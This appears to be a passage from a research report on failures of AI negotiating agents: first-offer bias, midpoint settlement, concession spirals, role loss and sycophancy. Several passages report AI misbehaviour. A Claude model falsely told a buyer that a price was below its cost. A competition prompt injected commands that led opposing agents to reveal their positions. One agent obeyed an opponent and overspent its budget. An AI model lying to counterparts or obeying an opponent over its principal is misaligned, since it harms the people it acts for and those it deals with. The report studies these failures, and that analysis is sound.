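An agent can also settle by taking the first acceptable price, without averaging the offers, as the early settlers in Zhu and colleagues' trial did. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found a similar habit in how agents choose between sellers. In their simulated market, customers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor, ask businesses' agents for details, and pay for one of the proposals they receive.

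The first proposal to arrive won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third rarely won. The researchers estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the smallest effect they found was below that range. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the stronger models.

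These rates don't measure how much the habit hurt the customers, but a separate experiment comes closer. When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a longer list brings in more poor proposals early on, which the agents then accept, but they did not test this separately.

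The 10 to 30 figure describes a choice among sellers, so it matters before the haggle starts and doesn't apply to a haggle between one buyer and one seller. A buyer's agent that bargains with whoever answers first may pay 79 to a fast seller when a slower one would have taken 67.

### The case for the midpoint

Splitting the difference has an advantage over most ways of haggling because two agents that both do it can't deadlock. The gap between their offers halves at every turn, and neither agent has to guess the other's limit or judge whether a final price is a bluff.

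People also tend to regard the result as fair. Bianchi and colleagues note that human bargainers split the difference too, and the people in *LLM Rationalis?* did so without being able to argue their case. Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other).

An average rating of 4 doesn't show that each deal was fair, because unfair deals in both directions could cancel out. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, although Haiku got worse prices. People evidently couldn't tell from a deal that their agent might have done better.

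A firm may reasonably accept midpoint settlement on a cheap item when only two or three dollars are at stake, because a certain deal at a roughly fair price may be worth more than a chance of an extra dollar. Saving messages is a poor reason to accept it, because eight messages cost about two cents at the prices used earlier. The certainty of a deal is harmful when no deal should happen. If the seller's floor were 85 and the buyer's ceiling 80, the offers would still close in on 60.

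How quick a midpoint deal is depends on whether one counts turns or seconds. Two agents that open at 100 and 40 and repeatedly split the difference need eight turns to bring their offers within 1 of each other. Model pairs in general are not especially fast in rounds, since Liang and Xu's took about three where theory predicts at most two. It is fair to call a midpoint deal "instant" because the whole exchange may last only seconds, or because one agent may accept as soon as the other names the midpoint, as the bike's buyer did, but not if "instant" means that the agents agree at the first exchange. A quick deal is not a sign of a fault, because perfectly competent players in Rubinstein's model settle in the first round.

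### When the midpoint is a fault

Opening offers are often arbitrary, and splitting the difference rewards whoever opens with the more extreme one. When the agents split once, every extra 1 on the list price adds 0.50 to the final price. A seller who knows that the buyer's agent splits can list at 130 instead of 100, which raises the midpoint with the buyer's offer of 40 from 70 to 85, above the buyer's ceiling. Some protocols set the price at the midpoint by rule. *Used Car Salesbots* does this, but only once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask.

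The loss can be larger when the agents bargain over several issues. Suppose the buyer and seller have agreed on a price and still have to settle the delivery date and the payment date. The buyer wants early delivery and late payment, and the seller wants the reverse. Each side spreads 100 points over the two issues according to how much it cares about each. The buyer puts 80 on delivery and 20 on payment, while the seller puts 20 on delivery and 80 on payment.

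| Agreement | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both dates | 40 + 10 = 50 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 100 |
| Buyer's delivery date, seller's payment date | 80 + 0 = 80 | 0 + 80 = 80 | 160 |
| Seller's delivery date, buyer's payment date | 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 40 |

Halving both issues looks fair but leaves each principal 30 points worse off than trading. The loss depends on how far their priorities differ. If the weights were 60/40 and 40/60, trading would give each side 60 points and halving would lose only 10 of them. With equal weights, halving would lose nothing. A single price leaves nothing to trade, so a midpoint that is harmless in that case can be wasteful when there are two issues.

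To find the trade, an agent has to learn what the other side cares about and then give way on one issue in return for a concession on the other. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether models do this. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, each with its own randomly drawn priorities, negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. In some conditions the buyer, the seller or both received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations.

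The agents understood the summaries. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities in their private reasoning with accuracy above 0.7. But the agents didn't use this knowledge to make trades. When only the seller had the summary, the buyer's result improved by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the seller's fell by 0.044. Sellers often gave up the car model or interior they preferred, and the price they got in return was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead. The first price either side named predicted the final price much better than the importance the two sides placed on price.

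Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to state, before every offer, what it would concede and what it wanted in return. Among informed pairs, this raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. The agents could write a sensible trade, but the next reply usually contained a different one.

The waste was smaller than in the two-date example. On the 0 to 1 scale, the average deal was between 0.05 and 0.10 from the nearest agreement that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. One reason may be that six of the ten terms were choices, such as colour, which agents can't split. Agents can settle at the midpoint on more terms when a contract is mostly dates, quantities and percentages, so a firm that negotiates such contracts should include them in its trial.

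## Recognising a concession spiral

In a concession spiral, only one agent gives something up, whereas both do when they split the difference. A spiral appears in the log of offers when one side concedes two or more times while the other holds its position or asks for more.

### Unanswered concessions

Each row below is a separate negotiation with the usual limits, a floor of 65 for the seller and a ceiling of 80 for the buyer.

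| Pattern | Seller's offers | Buyer's offers | What the buyer gave and got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual concession | 100, 88, 80, 75 | 40, 55, 66, then accepts 75 | Came up 26 before accepting, while the seller came down 25 |
| Concession spiral | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 60, 75, 90 | Came up 50 and got nothing |
| Single bad acceptance | 100, 94, 88 | 40, 45, then accepts 88 | Came up 5 while the seller came down 12, then accepted a price 8 above its ceiling |

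In the last row the buyer bargained well until its final turn, so only a check on the agreed price would catch the mistake. A spiral is visible earlier and may never break a limit. If the buyer in the second row had stopped at 75, it would have stayed within its ceiling but shown the seller that it could get 75 without lowering its price.

A program can count unanswered concessions. The count goes up by one whenever an agent makes its offer worse for itself although the other side has not improved on its own best earlier offer, and it returns to zero when the other side does improve. If the alarm is set at two, it goes off when the buyer in the second row offers 75, one raise before the buyer exceeds its ceiling. Like the count of unchanged terms used to spot loops, this count should ignore trivial changes and cover every term, because a buyer who pays more for free delivery has received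 something in return.

The alarm doesn't always mean a fault. Suppose a seller has said that 75 is final, and the buyer raises its offer from 66 to 70 and then to 75. The buyer has made two raises without a concession in return, but it pays no more than if it had accepted 75 at once, and the seller might have taken 70.

A planned climb in offers can raise a buyer's average gain. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* tested buyers against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, with offers that rose by formula from 50% to 100% of the buyer's budget, whatever the seller did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed 67.1% of its haggles on this schedule, down from 99.8% when it chose its own offers, but its average gain per haggle rose from $6.10 to $40.60. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse as a buyer on the schedule, with its deal rate falling from 100% to 12.2% and its gain from $14.40 to $6.30. The formula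 fixed the last offer in advance, so no buyer on the schedule could climb past its budget, whereas an agent in a spiral has no preset end point.

### When each move feeds the next

Some spirals die out and others speed up. Suppose the buyer raises its offer, and the seller takes this as a sign of weakness and raises its price by b times as much. The buyer then raises its offer by a times the seller's increase. This gives:

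buyer's next raise = a × b × buyer's last raise

If a × b is below 1, each raise is smaller than the one before, and the raises add up to the first raise ÷ (1 − a × b). If a × b is above 1, the raises grow until something stops them. In the table, the buyer starts at 40 and the seller at 100, the buyer's first raise is 10, and b is 0.5.

| Buyer's raise | Buyer's offer, product 0.6 | Seller's price, product 0.6 | Buyer's offer, product 1.5 | Seller's price, product 1.5 |
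|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 105 | 50 | 105 |
| 2nd | 56 | 108 | 65 | 112.50 |
| 3rd | 59.60 | 109.80 | 87.50 | 123.75 |
| 4th | 61.76 | 110.88 | 121.25 | 140.63 |
| 5th | 63.06 | 111.53 | 171.88 | |

With a product of 0.6, the buyer's offers approach 65 and stay below its ceiling of 80. The seller's price approaches 112.50, so the agents deadlock. With a product of 1.5, the buyer exceeds its ceiling on the third raise, and on the fifth it offers more than the seller is asking.

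Growing concessions do less harm when the seller answers a buyer's raise with a cut, because larger moves then bring the two offers together sooner. They are dangerous when a concession by one side leads the other to ask for more.

In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon, neither of them a language model, met the growth condition while selling new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book that cost as little as $35.54 used. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out their rules from the daily prices (quoted in Braverman, *Amazon's $24m book*, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which then set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's. The product is 1.268, so both prices rose by nearly 27% a day. According to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, the two copies cost $1,730,045.91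 and $2,198,177.95 when Eisen first looked, a ratio of 1.270589, which matches bordeebook's rule. Ten more rounds take the higher price to $23,698,655.93, the peak that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives for 18 April, when profnath noticed. A smaller markup by bordeebook would also have made the prices grow, though more slowly, as long as it was above 0.17%. Because both programs were sellers, neither was conceding to the other, so the case illustrates the arithmetic of a spiral but not a failed haggle.

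Language models don't follow fixed multiples, but they came close in the road-sharing deadlock where the two claims always added up to 1.15. Both multiples were 1, so the moves neither shrank nor grew. By the test used here, the deadlock was also a concession spiral, in which the self-driving side made four concessions.

### Giving way to a falling bid

*MERIT* includes a negotiation over a camera in which a reader could easily blame the wrong side. The buyer, GPT-4o-mini, would pay up to $500, and the seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a cost of $400.

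| Turn | Agent | Move | Buyer's best offer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller | Asks $550 | |
| 2 | Buyer | Offers $480 | $480 |
| 3 | Seller | Asks $515 | $480 |
| 4 | Buyer | Offers $475 | $480 |
| 5 | Seller | Asks $500 | $480 |
| 6 | Buyer | Offers $450 | $480 |
| 7 | Seller | Refuses and holds at $500 | $480 |
| 8 | Buyer | Offers $480 | $480 |
| 9 | Seller | Accepts $480 | $480 |

The researchers list this under irrational concessions and call the buyer's behaviour "unstable anchoring". They argue that a buyer that goes from $480 down to $450 and back up weakens its own position. That may be true against a person, who might walk away. In this log, though, the seller came down by $70 in all, while the buyer finished where it had started.

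The haggle also shows why the count should compare each offer with the same side's best earlier offer. A program that compared it only with the previous one would have counted the buyer's return from $450 to $480 as a $30 concession, although the buyer had already offered $480 six turns before.

The seller made an error of its own at turn 7. It reasoned privately that $450 was below its cost, but its instructions put the cost at $400, so accepting would have gained it $50. The error happened to help, because the refusal brought the buyer back to $480. The spiral cost the seller little, since the buyer had opened only $20 below its limit and the seller kept $80 of a possible $100. The buyer noted privately that $500 matched its budget, so a seller that held at $500 might have got $20 more.

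This is one transcript from two older models, and the researchers give no rate for such reversals, which they associate mainly with smaller models.

### Accepting a loss in one move

The evidence is better for single bad acceptances, even in a recent model. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied how much bargaining agents should know about each other. In their price haggle, two copies of the same model played a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value, both between 20 and 100. Each haggle was limited to two, four or six messages, and the last could only accept or refuse.

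The researchers chose 15 pairs of cost and value, all of which allowed a profitable deal. The surplus was at most 15 in a third of the pairs, between 15 and 35 in another third, and larger in the rest. Each pair ran with the seller opening and with the buyer opening, which gives 90 haggles per model at each of three levels of information. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own limit. At the middle level they also knew that a profitable price existed, and at the highest they knew both limits.

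Claude Sonnet 5, one of ten models tested, tried to accept a loss-making price in eight haggles at the lowest level, five at the middle level and none at the highest. Each time, the prompt had given it its own limit and the formula for its payoff, and had said that ending without a deal paid zero and that agreement earned no extra reward. A safeguard in the program blocked all 13 trades.

In one of these haggles, the seller's cost was 35 and the buyer valued the item at 41.4. The seller asked 70, the buyer offered 32, the seller came down to 55, and the buyer accepted. In its private explanation, the buyer calculated a loss of 13.6 and recommended rejecting the offer. The agent's explanation contradicted its decision in this way in 11 of the 13 cases, and in the other two the agent wrongly called the price profitable.

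The format of the replies may be part of the cause. The prompt asked for the decision first and the reasoning last. A model writes its reply in order, so it may have committed to accepting before it did the subtraction. The researchers also set the models to low reasoning effort, which left less room to work out the answer beforehand. They didn't test either explanation, but a firm could easily test the first by moving the reasoning ahead of the decision and running the same haggles again.

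The safeguard kept the buyer from losing 13.6, but because the buyer had accepted on the last message, both sides got nothing from a haggle with a surplus of 6.4. The likely reason there were no bad acceptances at the highest level is that a seller who knows the buyer's limit is 41.4 has little reason to ask for 55, so a loss-making price would rarely reach the buyer.

We can learn almost nothing about spirals from these 13 cases, because the haggles were too short. With two messages, neither side can change its offer, and with four, only the opening side can, once. Even with six, the opening side can concede only twice and the other side once. The short format made it almost certain that each acceptance would be a single mistake.

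### Demands that rise near the end

The same experiment gives some evidence on the other half of a spiral, where one side responds to a concession by asking for more. In haggles of six messages, the fifth is the last chance to make an offer. Erdogan and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.1 demanded more in that message than in its previous offer.

| GPT-5.1's opponent | What the agents knew | Haggles in which GPT-5.1 made a last offer | Last offers that demanded more |
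|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | A profitable price exists | 5 of 30 | 2 of 5 |
| A copy of itself | Both limits | 17 of 30 | 13 of 17 |
| Another model | A profitable price exists | 49 of 90 | 19 of 49 |
| Another model | Both limits | 70 of 90 | 53 of 70 |

A seller that had asked for 74 in the running example might therefore ask for 78 on its last turn, once it knew the buyer could pay 80. The researchers warn that knowing the buyer's limit also affects which negotiations reach the fifth message, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

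Agents facing such demands sometimes resisted. In a related game where agents exchanged goods instead of haggling over a price, GPT-5.1 called a proposal "more balanced" although the proposal raised GPT-5.1's own share of the gain from 26.7% to 93.3%. Its opponent, another copy of GPT-5.1, objected, and they settled on more even terms.

In short price haggles, the other side gave in more often. Copies of GPT-5.1 with four messages reached a deal in 93.3% of haggles when they knew both limits, and in 70% when they knew only that a profitable price existed. But the deals were far less even when they knew both limits. On a scale where an equal split scores 1, the average fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about what a 94 to 6 split would score. In the running example, that would put the price at about 79 if the seller had the upper hand. Accepting a small gain on the last message is reasonable, because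 refusing earns nothing. The weaker side made one large concession at the end, so a count of unanswered concessions would probably have missed it.

False statements can also put pressure on the other side. In one haggle, Claude Sonnet 5 was selling at a cost of 22.4 and told the buyer, GPT-5.1, that 25 was below its cost, though it had privately calculated that 25 would earn it 2.6. The buyer reasoned that the seller's cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer to 26, just under its own limit of 26.6. The seller refused, and the haggle ended without a deal. The seller had meanwhile come down from 45 to 34, so this was mutual concession, not a spiral. The offers alone would not have shown that the seller's claim was false.

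### Paying more on each repeat order

A buyer can also accept worse terms from one purchase to the next. If it pays 67 for an item, then 71, then 76, each negotiation may look normal on its own. *E-Commerce Bench* lets us look for this pattern because the agents in its simulated year bought the same items from the same suppliers many times.

Ordinary program code decided every supplier's prices, concessions and acceptances, and a language model only put those decisions into words. The code conceded less to buyers who conceded quickly, but no buyer could talk it below a supplier's price floor. Each floor stayed the same all year, so rising costs did not cause a climbing price, although a supplier's opening quote could change between purchases.

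The researchers compared each repeat order with the lowest price the agent had already paid the same supplier for the same item. They averaged the excess over that price, then divided it by the average excess after shuffling the same prices into a random order. A result above 1 means the agent tended to get its low prices early and pay more later. Of the 18 models, 16 scored above 1, and the median was 1.369. GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned the most money overall, scored 1.217. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at 0.834, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.918, did better than a random order.

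One buyer in the study made nine purchases from a supplier whose floor was ¥101.27. After several deals near that floor, it raised its bids during one negotiation, accepted the supplier's standing quote, and never got the low price back. In another case, GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones at ¥720 each in July and offered the same supplier ¥740 each for 20 more in August. The supplier's code accepted the offer, and the second order cost ¥400 more than it would have at the July price.

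The buyers in these cases may have bid against themselves without knowing it. The program deleted the oldest part of the transcript when it grew too long, and it did not show agents their past deals again. An agent that wanted to remember a price had to save it in its notes, but only 2.1% of all the models' tool calls were for notes. The researchers list the deleted text, the neglected notes and the models' inability to learn during a run as possible causes, but they did not separate their effects. A tester could check the role of forgetting by putting the lowest past price into the prompt before each repeat order. If prices stopped climbing, forgetting would be the likely cause.

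### How common spirals are

Claude Sonnet 5's 13 attempts at one-off bad acceptances amount to 4.8% of its 270 haggles. A milder version is taking the first quote without bargaining, which buyers did in 636 of the 11,987 honest deals in *E-Commerce Bench*, or 5.3%. These may not all have been mistakes, because some of the quotes may already have been close to the supplier's floor.

There is no comparable figure for spirals, because neither Erdogan and colleagues nor the *MERIT* researchers counted runs of concessions. The over-budget and below-cost rates from Zhu and colleagues' trial give a rough upper bound, for the models tested, on spirals that end in a deal beyond the agent's limit, since they include every such deal, whether the agent reached it in steps or in one move. They leave out spirals that stop inside the limit or end without a deal. A firm that wants a rate for its own agents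 has to count spirals in its logs, using haggles long enough for each side to make at least three offers.

Two agents can't both be in a spiral over a single price during the same turns, because the seller's cut answers the buyer's raise. They could still both give too much if they kept conceding after their offers had met. Suppose a seller asks 70 and the buyer offers 75 instead of accepting. If the seller then drops to 68 and the buyer goes up to 78, both are worsening their own terms when they could already have closed the deal. Some buyers do bid above the asking price, including those that take on the seller's role by mistake, and this could start such an exchange. Neither the camera haggle nor the three conversations that Erdogan and colleagues print in full shows both sides conceding this way at once.

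## Testing whether shared training is the cause

Many of these failures look like two agreeable models indulging each other, and most models go through similar training. Anthropic gave a version of this explanation for Project Vend, where it thought Claude's training to be helpful had made the shop's agents too accommodating. The explanation combines two claims. Training may give each agent a bad habit that it would show with any counterpart, and two similarly trained agents may do worse together than either would with a different partner. If only the first claim is true, a firm gains nothing by choosing a model unlike its counterpart's.

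### Six possible causes

At least six causes could produce the same bad transcript. A tester can look for each by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training towards agreeableness | A base model, which has had only the text-prediction stage, and its post-trained version | Only the post-trained version gives way |
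| Similar training text across developers | Self-play and cross-play | Mixed pairs fail less often |
| Habits of fairness learned from human writing | Scripted counterparts with different opening prices | The agent meets every script halfway, however extreme its opening |
| Weak arithmetic or instruction-following | The same agent with and without a program that works out its gain from each offer | The program's figures prevent most bad deals |
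| The prompt | The same model under different instructions | The failure rate changes with the wording |
| No cost of delay | The same prompt with and without a charge per turn | Agents stop sooner when turns cost something |

Some results fit more than one explanation. If mixed pairs fail as often as matched ones, similarity between the agents may not matter, or the two developers' models may be too similar for the swap to test it. A scripted counterpart helps distinguish these explanations, because an agent that fails just as often against a script doesn't need a similar partner to fail. If a model trained to bargain stops failing under the same prompt and rules, then the prompt and rules did not make the failure inevitable.

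To measure the effect of likeness, a tester needs all four pairings of two models, A and B:

likeness effect = (AA + BB) ÷ 2 − (AB + BA) ÷ 2

Each pair of letters stands for a failure rate, with the seller's model first. Suppose copies of A deadlock in 40% of negotiations and copies of B in 20%. If the mixed pairs deadlock in 30%, the effect is zero, and each model's own tendency to deadlock explains the failures. If they deadlock in 15%, pairing a model with its own copy adds 15 points. With 200 negotiations per pairing and rates near 30%, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the trial would detect an effect of 15 points but not one of 3.

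### Buyers that take on the seller's role

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce, varied several of these factors at once but measured a different failure, echoing, in which an agent abandons its assigned role and talks like the other side. The study paired 22 versions of the buyer with three sellers, for 66 configurations. The buyers ran on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the same model at a different reasoning level counted as a separate version. The conversations covered hotel bookings, car sales, supply contracts, and exchanges between a doctor and a patient. There were more than 2,500 conversations, or roughly 40 per configuration.

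In one hotel booking, the seller offered to add late checkout for $20, raising the price to $160. The buyer replied that it had saved the offer and asked whether it could help with anything else. The buyer's prompt gave 3 points for late checkout and subtracted 1 for each extra dollar, so the addition left its principal 17 points worse off. Talking like the seller can also help the buyer. In a car negotiation, the dealer's agent asked $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer's agent replied as if it were the dealer, offering the car with the camera for $35,000, and the dealer's agent agreed.

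GPT-4o read the conversations and flagged cases where an agent lost its role. Across the buying and selling settings, the rate ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the buyer's model. Some models' rates varied between those settings, as the ranges in the table show.

| Buyer's model | Conversations with a lost role |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |
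| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |

The absolute rates depend on which model is the judge. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of 150 conversations, but in a separate sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% and GPT-4.1 flagged 46.2%.

The study also reports that 93% of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, but the researchers looked for lost roles only in those conversations. The results therefore show that an agent can lose its role and still complete a deal, which the completion rate would miss, but not whether an agent that loses its role is more likely to deadlock.

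Reasoning before each reply made little difference. Models that reasoned lost their role in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and the rates were almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The smallest Llama model also kept its role more often than several much larger ones. Both results count against careless thinking as the main cause.

Agents lost their role at turn 7.6 on average, with a median of 8. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that agents follow their instructions less closely as the conversation grows. But conversations with a lost role lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the change came near the end, when sellers confirm orders and thank customers. In two of the published hotel transcripts, the buyer lost its role while confirming a booking. The stage of the negotiation may therefore matter as much as its length.

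Firmer prompts helped a little. The strictest version told the buyer that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash still lost its role in most conversations. The researchers also added a reminder of the role to the transcript every few turns, but the buyer copied it into its own messages.

Changing the reply format worked better. Each reply had to state the agent's role in one field and give the message in another, and the program passed only the message to the other side. The rate then fell to about 9% for the GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The researchers couldn't test Gemini models this way, and those had performed worst, so leaving them out explains part of the drop from the study's highest rates. Still, the result suggests that some agents fail because the instruction is far back in the text, since stating the role puts it immediately before the message the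 model is about to write.

Shekkizhar and colleagues think post-training is the underlying cause, because it mostly trains models to act as helpful service staff and a buyer's role reverses that. Buyers did lose their roles more often than sellers. But the researchers chose the three sellers partly for seldom losing their roles, which alone would produce some of that difference.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 had low failure rates even though they also went through post-training as assistants, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as GPT-4o, which did far worse when buying cars. So post-training alone can't be enough to cause the failure, although some detail of how a developer does it could be. Because the study didn't include a base model, it can't show whether the habit was there before post-training.

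### Repetition without any instructions

The experiment with two models and no instructions, mentioned in the discussion of loops, did use base models, which have not gone through post-training. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected Mistral Nemo, from Mistral and Nvidia, to Meta's Llama 2 13B. They started 50 conversations with sentences from novels, news reports, scientific papers, Wikipedia and GPT-4o, and each model then wrote 25 times in each. By their own reading, 35 of the 50 fell into repetition.

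Politeness training therefore isn't necessary for a loop, and text prediction alone may be enough to cause one. The two models also came from different developers, so pairing different models doesn't reliably prevent loops.

However, this experiment is very different from a haggle. Each model saw only the other's latest output, often cut off mid-sentence, whereas a bargaining agent normally sees the whole transcript and has a goal and a command for accepting. Both models are also old and small by current standards. The researchers report no conversations between two copies of one model or between post-trained versions, so the experiment can't measure the effect of similarity between the models or of post-training.

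### Agreement between agents

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with someone at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes how post-training can produce it. People who rate a model's replies often prefer agreeable ones. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and it learns to score agreement highly. They then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

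The ratings concern replies to users, but the habit could carry over to an opponent, because programs usually give a model the other agent's messages as if they were a user's. In the Salesforce study, a Gemini 2.5 Pro buyer wrote privately that "the user" wouldn't care about its score, apparently meaning the hotel's agent.

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested agreement between agents in quiz debates. Two agents answered a question, read each other's answers and could change their own. Among the cases where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right, the researchers counted how often at least one agent ended with a wrong answer.

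| Pair | Failures, broad-knowledge quiz | Failures, common-sense quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 62.7% | 81.7% |
| Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 62.1% | 86.4% |
| One of each | 55.3% | 80.4% |

By the formula above, likeness added 7.1 points on the first quiz and 3.6 on the second. Both effects are small compared with the failure rates. The count also includes debates in which the agents never agreed, so it combines cases of giving way with cases of refusing to. The mixed pair also did not answer more questions correctly overall than two copies of Qwen3-32B. In a quiz, an agent should give way when the other has the better answer, but a buyer has no such reason to move towards a seller's price.

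The format of the exchange also matters. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extra turns and chances to reconsider raised models' truth bias, roughly their readiness to take a statement as true, by about 11 points. The increase was nearly the same for reasoning and non-reasoning models. A long haggle gives an agent many such chances, so a model that holds firm in a single reply may be easier to sway after ten.

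A transcript alone rarely shows that sycophancy was the cause. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that it is hard to distinguish from related behaviours. A buyer that raises its offer from 60 to 75 may be eager to please, may believe a false claim about the seller's costs, or may have lost track of its ceiling.

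### How alike models are when they bargain

If models had all learned from human writing to share fairly, two copies of any model should divide the surplus about equally. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 came close, with 48.5% going to the buyer and 51.5% to the seller, but two copies of o3 split it 32.3% to 67.7%. Liang and Xu's results also varied widely by developer.

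Two equally strong bargainers can end up in the middle, so an even split doesn't prove a fairness habit. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, split evenly with itself but not when it bought from other firms' models.

The ultimatum game would separate the two explanations. One side proposes a price, and the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose the buyer's agent has been told that the seller is a program that accepts any price of 65 or more. A purely self-interested buyer with a ceiling of 80 would offer 65. If the agent offered 72.50, the risk of a refusal couldn't explain it, and fairness would be the likely reason.

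The tournament also provides evidence against similarity between agents as the cause of bad concessions. In haggles where no deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold below its floor price 2.3% of the time on average, but 11.5% of the time when the buyer was o3, a strong and aggressive bargainer. Each seller faced five buyers over the same 200 haggles, so the 23 bad sales to o3 account for GPT-4.1's whole average, and it made none to its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern, with a rate of 9.5% against o3 and 1.9% overall.

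Language models seem to share some caution. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and Bayesian agents (programs that update probabilities by formula) in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents gained the most by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often refused. People and language models earned similar totals, but the language models traded more conservatively. The rules therefore didn't force anyone to be cautious. The comparison doesn't show whether the caution came from human writing, post-training or the instructions.

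### What the prompt changes

In a competition at MIT, every negotiating agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and only the instructions varied. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write the prompts. The agents met in a round-robin of about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. The version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

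GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals but earned less per deal. Agents with dominant prompts earned more when they reached a deal. Since every agent used the same model, training can't explain these differences. Agents with warm prompts also expressed gratitude far more often (correlation 0.67), so a principal who asks for a friendly agent may get more of the messages that feed a courtesy loop.

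The comparison is limited because people chose what to write, so those who wrote warm prompts may have differed in other ways, such as how firmly they stated a limit. The competition also used only GPT-4o-mini, so we can't tell whether a prompt that works on it would work on another model. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had little effect of their own. The competitors had days to test and refine their prompts, whereas Anthropic's employees described what they wanted in a short interview.

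The prompt that won the most value placed commands in its messages that led opposing agents to reveal their positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. This works because the model treats text from its opponent as an instruction. Poor instruction-following can therefore mean obeying an opponent as well as ignoring the principal, as an agent did in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* when it paid $900 for an iPhone on a budget of $500.

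### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then went through reinforcement learning, in which they bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a reward after each haggle. The researchers tested every version against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which was not used in training.

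| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's share of the surplus as buyer, against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Smaller model's sales below its floor when no deal was possible, against o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |
| Larger model's deal rate as seller when a deal was possible, against GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |

After imitation training, the models gave away less of the surplus, especially on cheap items. For the cheapest fifth of items, the smaller model's share of the surplus as a buyer against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. The smaller model also nearly stopped selling below its floor. But the larger model, which now conceded less easily, failed to close about half of the possible deals as a seller.

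The rewards reversed all three changes, perhaps because of how the researchers calculated them. Part of the reward was the agent's share of the surplus, which counted as zero whether the agent left or accepted a loss. A seller with a floor of 65 got the same score on this part for selling at 60 as for walking away, and a slightly higher score for selling at 66. The seller therefore had a reason to close deals and no direct penalty for selling at a loss.

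This is the most direct evidence that training can cause bad concessions, because the smaller model's below-floor sales rose from 1 to 26 in 400 haggles after the change. But the larger model's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout. The rewards also differ from the human ratings used in ordinary post-training, so the experiment shows that rewarding a model for closing deals can cause bad concessions, but not that commercial models acquired the habit that way.

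### A verdict on each failure

| Failure | Training gives agents the habit | Likeness between the agents makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Untested | Untested |
| Loop | Well supported for bare text prediction, plausible for haggles | Untested |
| Midpoint settlement | Plausible | Untested |
| Concession spiral | Plausible | Untested, with some evidence against it for single bad deals |

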